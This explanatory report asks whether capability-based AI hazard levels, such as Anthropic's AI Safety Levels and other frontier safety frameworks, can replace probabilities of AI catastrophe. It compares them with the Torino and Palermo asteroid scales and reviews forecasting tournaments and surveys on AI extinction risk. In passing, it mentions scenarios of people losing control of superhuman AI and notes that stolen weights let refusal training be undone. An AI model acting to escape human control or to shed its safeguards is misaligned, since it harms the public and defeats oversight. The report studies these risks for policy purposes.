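# AI hazard levels modeled on biosafety levels, and whether they can replace probabilities of catastrophe

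## What is a hazard level, and how does it differ from a probability?

An AI hazard level is a category that a developer or a government assigns to an advanced AI model according to what the model can do. There are only a few categories, ordered from less to more dangerous, and each usually requires the developer to take certain precautions. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first such scheme in 2023. It called its categories AI Safety Levels and modeled them loosely on biosafety levels, the four sets of practices, equipment and building features that laboratories use for work with biological agents. Other developers followed with frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report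 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide.

People also describe the danger from AI with a catastrophe probability, a numerical estimate of the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a comparable disaster. Forecasters and AI researchers have published many such estimates, which differ enormously. Unlike a hazard level, which describes a particular model, a catastrophe probability depends on future events, including what criminals, companies and governments will do with models that do not exist yet.

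### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

Specialists in food safety, natural disasters and engineering distinguish "hazard" from "risk", which are near synonyms in everyday speech, although their definitions vary somewhat by field. In this report, a hazard is something that can cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Likelihood is the chance that a stated harm happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity.

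The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains the difference in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. A tiger is a hazard wherever it lives because it can badly injure a person. It poses little risk to visitors when it is behind a zoo fence, but a hiker who meets it in the wild is in serious danger. The tiger could inflict the same injuries in both places, but exposure, the extent to which people come into contact with the hazard, is different. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, adds vulnerability, the conditions that make people or places more susceptible to harm once a hazard reaches them.

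Likelihood and severity mean little without units. A 1 percent chance of an attack this afternoon is much more alarming than a 1 percent chance over a lifetime. Governments sometimes define severity with numbers. For example, the United Kingdom's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

The same distinction applies to AI. If a model can guide a novice through the production of a lethal virus, that ability is a hazard. The risk also depends on many other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several: how many malicious people there are, how competent and how willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Two countries could therefore face quite different risks from the same model.

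### What an ordered category can and cannot do

A hazard level ranks a danger and triggers a response to it. The trigger is at least as useful as the ranking, because a developer or regulator can decide in advance what each level requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body of the large AI developers, warns that decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc when limits aren't set beforehand. A company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the danger acceptable, and this is harder to do if it published the rule a year earlier.

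Levels usually have numbers, which can lead people to do arithmetic that the levels don't support. In the standard account of this problem, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) called a scale ordinal if it records only which of two things is greater, as the scale of mineral hardness does. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others that keep the same order, so a calculation is trustworthy only if its result doesn't change when they are replaced. Averages are not trustworthy because their results can change.

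Suppose company A has one model at level 1 and one at level 4, and company B has one at level 2 and one at level 3. Both average 2.5. If we rename the four levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, which preserves their order, A averages 5.5 and B still averages 2.5, so A looks worse. If we rename them 1, 8, 9 and 10 instead, A still averages 5.5 but B averages 8.5, so B looks worse, even though the models haven't changed. Adding levels fails for the same reason, so two models at level 2 do not amount to one at level 4. Stevens conceded that averaging ranks often leads to useful results. He attributed the error to the unequal size of the steps between ranks, and nobody knows the size of those steps for hazard levels.

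A hazard level also cannot show whether safeguards are worth their cost. If the safeguards for level 3 cost a developer $50 million a year, whether they are worth the money depends on how many deaths or how much damage they prevent, and a "3" cannot be converted into either. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found the same problem with risk matrices, the colored grids in which organizations rate dangers by frequency and severity. He showed that the categories cannot guide an effective division of resources among precautions. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under a tenth.

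*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from Cox's work in which ratings rank two risks in the wrong order. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, around the clock, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill would rate as negligible in severity and the ten-pound spill as marginal or even critical, so the ten-pound leak would rank as the higher risk. But the one-ounce leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the other leak loses.

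That reversal comes from combining two coarse scales, so a level based on capability alone avoids it because it has no frequency scale. Such a level can still suffer from range compression, another fault Cox identified, in which very different dangers are put in the same category. Two models at the same level may differ greatly in the harm they make possible, and level 3 for hacking and level 3 for biology need not be equally dangerous.

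Schemes also differ in what they classify. Risk groups sort biological agents into four classes by the harm they do to people and communities. Biosafety levels classify sets of precautions. Astronomers use the Torino scale to grade potential asteroid impacts by their probability and energy. Of these three schemes, only the Torino scale takes probability into account.

Mixing up these uses leads to misunderstandings. A laboratory can adopt strict precautions for a microbe whose danger is still unknown, and an AI developer can do the same for a model it has not finished testing. A reader who mistakes the level of precaution for a rating of the model will then believe that the tests found more than they did. Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" at first covered classes of model along with their safeguards, but since October 2024 it has meant the safeguards alone.

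### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In AI policy, the boundaries between levels come in three main types, which differ in what someone has to measure.

A compute threshold is a limit set by the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in a class with heavier duties. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the total before training starts, but the count is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less computation than before, so a fixed limit can miss small but harmful models and include large but harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

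A capability threshold is a specified ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. One example is giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do a specified dangerous task or help a person do it. By early 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common type of threshold in company frameworks. They are more closely tied to actual harm than a count of operations is, but they don't account for the circumstances in which people will use the model.

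A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might be a rule that a new model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a set number of percentage points.

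In principle, a risk threshold is the best of the three, because it limits what people care about and lets a regulator hold hacking and bioweapons to the same standard. Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advised companies in 2024 to rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. Aviation regulators have records of past failures and a good understanding of how aircraft break, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that company frameworks still typically had no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

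Not everyone uses these terms this way. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by what models could do, which are capability thresholds under the definitions above.

### If a model can do X, then safeguards Y

A capability threshold matters in practice once someone attaches an obligation to it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if they are not ready. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

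Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "if" part is a model that can advise a malicious person, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" part is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

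This form of commitment is attractive for political as much as technical reasons, because people can support it without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon can support it because it will bring in protections soon, while those who expect them in the distant future, or never, can support it because they think it will require little more than a program of tests. The condition has also become less hypothetical since Karnofsky wrote. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

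Crossing a capability threshold does not settle whether a release is acceptable. In the process described by the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a dangerous capability prompts a closer assessment, and the developer then judges whether its safeguards are good enough for the model to go ahead. The paper states that the capability alone does not guarantee harm in the setting where the developer plans to use the model.

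The if-then form still involves probability. Karnofsky's "substantial chance" of success is a conditional probability, since it assumes that somebody makes the attempt and leaves aside how many people will. He also grants that whether a commitment is wise depends on how much risk the weapons in question pose. Two people can therefore agree on the form of the rule and still disagree about where to put X and how expensive Y should be, partly because they disagree about likelihood.

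### The officials' problem

Suppose a government wants to forbid companies from publishing the weights of their most powerful models. The ban would burden the businesses and researchers who build on freely available models, many of whom think an AI catastrophe is far-fetched. An official who defends the ban by citing a 10 percent chance of extinction has to explain where that number comes from. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no available explanation is good enough. In their view, a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and current extinction estimates are such beliefs. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions.

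Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

A capability level seems to offer officials a way around the argument over the probability of catastrophe. They could show that a model passed a test and apply a rule already in place. A skeptic about extinction could check the result without accepting anyone's forecast. This requires an anchor, meaning a quantity or test that outsiders can check and that determines which level applies. Training compute fits that definition fairly well but is a poor measure of danger. Capability tracks danger better, but a model that fails a test may pass it after someone rewords the request, trains it further or gives it more tools. The first thing to establish is therefore whether a capability level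 can serve as an anchor at all.

A hazard level leaves out likelihood. A reliable test could show that a model is able to help with a weapon, but not how often anyone would try to get that help or how much an expensive safeguard would reduce the expected number of deaths. The people who pay for the safeguard are entitled to ask about both.

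## What made the asteroid scale credible?

Astronomers already have a hazard scale that governments act on. In January 2025, NASA warned other American agencies and, through an international network, the United Nations about 2024 YR4, a newly discovered asteroid that had reached level 3 of 10 on the Torino scale. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a NASA review, recounts that astronomers had calculated a chance of just over 1 percent that the asteroid would hit Earth in 2032. That probability put the asteroid at level 3, and nobody treated the level as a substitute for it.

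The Torino scale is relevant to AI hazard levels because officials trusted it and outsiders could check the numbers behind it. Unlike AI hazard levels, it accounts for the likelihood of an impact, so it is not a direct precedent.

### From an orbit to a level

To place a possible impact on the Torino scale, astronomers need the probability of a collision and the kinetic energy the object would release. The table condenses NASA's official description of each level.

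| Level | Zone | Chance of collision | Damage if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter | Little or none |
| 1 | Green | Extremely unlikely | Not specified |
| 2 | Yellow | Very unlikely | Not specified |
| 3 | Yellow | 1 percent or more | Localized destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | 1 percent or more | Regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain | Regional devastation |
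| 6–7 | Orange | Serious but uncertain | Global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red | Certain | Localized destruction |
| 9 | Red | Certain | Regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | Certain | Global climatic catastrophe |

Richard Binzel, the planetary scientist who devised the scale, explained in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) that "certain" means a probability above 99 percent.

The probability comes from telescope observations. Observers measure an asteroid's position against the background stars on as many nights as they can and send the results to a central office, the Minor Planet Center. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian group called NEODyS then each calculate orbits from the same data. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. The probability of impact is roughly the share of those orbits that hit Earth. Astronomers don't know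 exactly how big the measurement errors are, and largely for this reason, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) warned in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* that these probabilities could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less.

An asteroid's impact energy is half its mass times its speed squared. Astronomers know the speed precisely from the orbit, but they usually have to infer the mass from brightness. They assume how much light the surface reflects to get a diameter, then assume a density to get the mass. A dark asteroid must be larger than a pale one to look equally bright, but dark asteroids also tend to be less dense, so errors in the two assumptions partly cancel. As a result, Chesley and colleagues could usually estimate mass to within a factor of about two from brightness alone.

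In January 2025 NASA estimated that 2024 YR4 was about 56 meters across and would be traveling at 17 kilometers per second if it hit Earth. At a density of 2.6 grams per cubic centimeter, the standard value that Chesley and colleagues proposed, it would weigh about 240,000 tonnes and release as much energy as about 8 megatons of TNT.

Sorting these numbers into eleven categories loses a lot of information. An impact 90 days away gets the same level as one 90 years away, so Binzel wanted astronomers always to report the date along with the level. The scale doesn't cover impacts more than a century ahead. Any impact below 1 megaton rates 0, even if it is certain. The 2013 explosion over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, at about half a megaton, would have rated 0, although it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

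The boundaries between levels can also exaggerate small differences. When 2024 YR4 first appeared, two of the three groups put it at level 1 and NASA's put it at 0, although their probabilities differed by less than 20 percent. The order of the levels is debatable too, since a local disaster that is certain (level 8) ranks above a global one that is only probable (level 7 at most). These faults do limited harm because the groups publish the probability and the date along with the level, so anyone who needs more detail can check them.

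### Binzel's index

Binzel began developing a rating system in the early 1990s. According to *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), he described it to the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1992 and presented a version at a United Nations conference in 1995, but it did not catch on. He hoped to prevent scares like the one in March 1998, when early calculations about an asteroid called 1997 XF11 led to the New York Post headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye".

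A workshop of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted a reworked version of the scale in June 1999 in Turin (Torino in Italian), and the union announced its endorsement on July 22. No known asteroid had rated above 1 by then, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*. Astronomers had therefore agreed on what the higher levels meant before any real case could give them a reason to argue about it.

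### The Palermo scale

Specialists have to decide which of many asteroids deserve scarce telescope time, and whole numbers from 0 to 10 are too coarse for that. Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale for them. It compares one possible impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object at least as energetic hits Earth before the same date:

Palermo value = log<sub>10</sub> [P ÷ (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E<sup>−0.8</sup>

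Here P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, E is its energy in megatons, and f is the background frequency per year. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, an explainer for the scale, a value of −2 means the impact is 1 percent as likely as a background impact, 0 means the two are equally likely, and +2 means the impact is 100 times as likely.

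NASA's probability for 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025, 7.84 years before the possible impact. With an energy of 8 megatons, the calculation runs as follows:

- f = 0.03 × 8<sup>−0.8</sup> ≈ 0.0057 per year, or one impact about every 176 years
- f × T ≈ 0.0057 × 7.84 ≈ 0.045
- P ÷ (f × T) ≈ 0.031 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 0.70
- log<sub>10</sub> 0.70 ≈ −0.16

ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025) lists a peak of −0.20. The small gap arises because ESA's own probability peaked at 2.8 percent, for which the formula gives −0.20. Doubling the asteroid's mass would raise the value by only about 0.24.

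The background frequency is much less certain than the arithmetic. Chesley and colleagues took it from a simple curve fitted to estimates published in 1994. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a briefing by one of NASA's orbit specialists (Farnocchia 2025), gives the average interval between impacts of this size as about 5,000 years, not 176. With that interval, 2024 YR4 at its peak would have been about 20 times as likely as a background impact, and its Palermo value would have been about +1.3. ESA, however, said that an object of this size hits Earth every few centuries and that the case was "not so unusual". Anyone can reproduce the −0.20, but experts differ almost thirtyfold on the background frequency that determines whether the asteroid stood out. The Torino level avoids this dispute because it depends only on the asteroid's own impact probability and energy.

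The two scales can also rank the same asteroids differently. ESA's list shows that 2002 NT7 reached +0.18 on the Palermo scale in 2002 but only level 1 on the Torino scale, whereas 2024 YR4 reached −0.20 and level 3. The Palermo formula gives extra weight to large objects because they rarely hit Earth, while Torino level 3 requires at least a 1 percent chance of collision.

Keeping the probability also lets specialists do arithmetic that levels don't permit. They can add the ratios for several possible impacts to get a combined risk, or multiply probability by energy to get an expected energy, which for 2024 YR4 at its peak was about 0.25 megatons. Chesley and colleagues, who use the term, suggested that an expected energy above 0.01 megatons for impacts in the next several decades should prompt an aggressive effort to determine the orbit more precisely.

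### Apophis and the 2005 rewording

Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 meters wide, has received the highest Torino rating so far. Astronomers found it in June 2004, observed it for two nights, then lost it until December 18. By December 23 it was at level 2, and the next day NASA raised it to level 4, with a 1.6 percent chance of impact in April 2029. The estimate peaked at 2.7 percent on December 27, according to *Predicting the Earth Encounters of (99942) Apophis*.

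The alarm ended that same day. *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* (Binzel, 2004), a statement for the IAU that used Apophis's original designation, reported that two astronomers had found faint traces of the asteroid in old images from the previous March. Those traces extended the record of its path by three months, enough to rule out an impact in 2029.

Astronomers were already rewriting the scale by then, because even low ratings had frightened people. The original text described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Binzel told Rayl that astronomers took this to mean someone should keep tracking the object, but the public thought scientists were worried. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's asteroid program, said such warnings had hurt the program's credibility. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) quotes his explanation that the public saw NASA predict an impact and then withdraw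 the prediction the next day.

Astronomers publicized the new wording in April 2005. It describes level 1 as a routine discovery that gives the public no cause for concern. Levels 2 to 4 went from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers", and the descriptions of levels 1 to 4 now say that further observations will probably lower the rating to 0. Levels 3 and 4 also include advice that public officials pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. In MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, Binzel said that the calculations were "exactly the same". The astronomers had concluded that the method of assigning levels was sound, but that they needed to give better advice with each level.

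Benny Peiser, a researcher whom Britt quotes in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, said the central issue was the reliability of the observations, which neither the Torino nor the Palermo scale conveys. Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until its first possible impact, and ignoring any case in which the result was below 0.01. This rule would have kept 2024 YR4 out of the news for about a month. It would not have prevented the alarm over Apophis, because six months of observations divided by 24 years is about 0.02. Marsden was right that a rating based on four days of data looks the same as one based on four months. The 2005 wording only partly addresses this by telling readers to expect a change.

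### 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. It was already fading, so they had only until about May 2025 to work out whether it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. After that, they didn't expect to see it again until 2028.

The probability passed 1 percent on January 27, which moved the asteroid from level 1 to level 3. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had already agreed to issue a warning whenever an object more than 10 meters wide had more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. On January 29, it sent the United Nations its first warning outside an exercise. The asteroid also met the guideline at which a separate group of space agencies starts planning a deflection mission. That group decided to wait because more observations were coming and a few months' delay would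 do little harm.

The probability kept rising for three more weeks, which alarmed many people but did not mean that the earlier figures were wrong. If an asteroid could be anywhere along a strip that is 100 Earth-widths long and includes Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the strip to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. Usually a later measurement shortens the strip until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025) explained this pattern on January 30, well before the peak.

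NASA's estimate of the chance of impact fell from 3.1 percent on February 18 to 1.5 percent the next day and 0.28 percent the day after, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero*. On February 24, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 percent, and the asteroid returned to level 0.

There was still a chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, a risk the Torino scale does not cover. That probability reached 4.3 percent after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025. The telescope found it again in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) uses those images to calculate that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center, give or take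 800. The paper also rules out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

Borzych judged the public communication a success overall, although this was NASA reviewing its own work. He did find some failures. One newspaper added countries to a map of possible impact sites, and others copied the altered map. Binzel expected some people to be irritated that they had worried for nothing. He told Griffin, in *Why we should get used to being worried about asteroids*, that this was "the price for honesty".

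### Three tests of an anchor

The reasons for trusting an asteroid rating suggest three tests for whatever a hazard level is based on, whether a probability or a capability, although critics of AI forecasting argue that asteroid methods do not transfer to AI. The level should depend on a measured quantity, other people should be able to repeat the calculation, and new observations should be able to settle whether the level is right. These are minimum requirements, because a quantity such as training compute can be easy to check without being a good guide to danger.

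Skeptics can examine measurements instead of having to rely on an expert's opinion. The impact probability for 2024 YR4 came from hundreds of recorded positions, and a skeptic could ask which telescope had supplied each one. The energy estimate was weaker at first because it relied on assumptions about the asteroid's surface and density. Astronomers initially put the diameter between 40 and 90 meters, so the mass could vary elevenfold even if the density were known. In March 2025, infrared measurements from the Webb telescope narrowed the diameter to between 53 and 67 meters, which reduced that variation to twofold. An anchor can therefore include assumptions if people state them openly and can later replace them with measurements.

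Repeating a calculation is most useful when the first results disagree. On January 21, 2025, NASA's group put the probability of impact at about 0.5 percent, ESA's at 0.99 percent, and NEODyS at 0.89 percent. Specialists from the three groups met on the next two days and traced the differences to choices such as how much weight to give each observation and which to reject. According to Farnocchia, they accepted that small differences would remain but agreed that all three estimates should cross 1 percent at the same time.

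Their agreement on January 27 was therefore partly arranged, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. The peak figures they published, 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 percent, are more convincing, and each put the asteroid at level 3. The Japanese space agency, using its own software, got slightly lower results. In 2026 de Wit and colleagues split into three teams that analyzed the Webb images separately, and their positions for the asteroid agreed closely.

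New observations can settle an asteroid forecast because the asteroid is already either on course for Earth or not. "Nature already has settled the question," Binzel said in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous* (Felton, 2025). Astronomers knew roughly when they would have the answer, so officials could sensibly put off expensive decisions. In mid-January, Farnocchia estimated a 70 percent chance that further data would push the probability of impact above 1 percent, which prepared NASA's managers for the rise.

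This test fails when nobody can make the observations. In 2002 Chesley and colleagues listed eight asteroids whose expected energy was above 0.01 megatons. Astronomers had used new data or old images to rule out seven of them. They had lost track of the eighth, 1994 WR12, and at the time could not confirm or dismiss the threat.

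## Why are probabilities of AI catastrophe contested?

Estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity fail all three tests that asteroid ratings pass. They don't come from a measured quantity, people with the same facts can reach very different numbers, and no observation will show who is right in time to help. Critics conclude that governments should disregard such estimates. Defenders mostly agree that the numbers are rough, but think officials who avoid them end up relying on something worse.

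### Past cases, theory and track records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they object to restricting people's freedom on the basis of extinction estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a theory, or a good record of predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

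Insurers predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether people would lose control of it.

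A theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The extrapolation is imprecise, as the disagreement over 2024 YR4's background frequency showed, but astronomers agree on what to count and can collect more data. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that assume a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is correct, we could not infer from it whether people could control the system.

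The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. People trust some forecasters without an explanation because those forecasters have often been right, and this works well for geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a question as different as human extinction from AI, and that a track record would not reveal whether a forecaster greatly overestimates rare dangers.

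One thought experiment compares two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that F also gets the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes confident errors severely. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, it would take about a trillion.

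The numbers are so large because G's floor matters for only 1 percent of events, and only slightly for those. If the floor is ε, F's average advantage per forecast is on the order of ε<sup>2</sup> under the logarithmic rule and ε<sup>3</sup> under the Brier score. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size, so it is roughly 1/ε<sup>4</sup> or 1/ε<sup>6</sup>. With ε at 0.01, that is about 10<sup>8</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> forecasts.

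This result depends heavily on the setup. Because F and G predict different events, luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where G's floor mattered, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament could be designed to detect forecasters like G, but its questions would have to resemble AI extinction closely enough for the result to carry over, so the objection about reference classes still applies.

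Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic rule also encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates, because the penalty is infinite for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

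### The 2022 tournament

The spread of estimates would matter less if informed people could reach agreement by debating. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether they could in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly on short-term political and economic questions.

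Participants wrote down forecasts and reasons, then revised them in teams over four stages, and the organizers awarded prizes for good written arguments. Since nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the others would say and earned more the closer they came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

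| AI outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

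Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants offer more mundane explanations, such as slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

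The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent, more than 160 times lower.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even perfectly rational people could fail to converge, so stubbornness may not be the whole explanation. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, evidence favors whichever theory made it more probable. Suppose a pessimistic theory puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, spread evenly over the years, while an optimistic theory puts it at practically zero. Ten years without a catastrophe are about 97 percent as probable under the pessimistic theory as under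 the optimistic one. After those ten years, someone who initially gave each theory 50 percent would still give the pessimistic theory about 49 percent.

People can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. If a new model finds many security flaws, a pessimist may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, while an optimist expects the scare to make governments act. A theory that predicts disaster by a certain date loses support as the date approaches without one, so the essay goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement untouched. But this evidence accumulates far too slowly to help an official who has to decide this year.

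By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal result in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

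This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' extinction estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor would if they had to choose. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 percent when they were told to assume that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070. Their low estimates therefore rested partly on doubts about AI progress, which they had underestimated in the short run. But the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risk, so the experts aren't necessarily right about extinction.

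### What the surveys asked

In 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 AI scientists and asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 answers. The question had no deadline, so one respondent could have had 2040 in mind and another the year 3000. It also combined extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. When organizers put a slightly altered version to the audience at a Harvard event before it began, the mean was 50.5 percent, but most of the audience had presumably come because they were already interested in the subject.

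When nobody has good evidence, agreement about a probability is not much more informative than disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the same survey question. The median was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human experts. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so their answers are far from independent.

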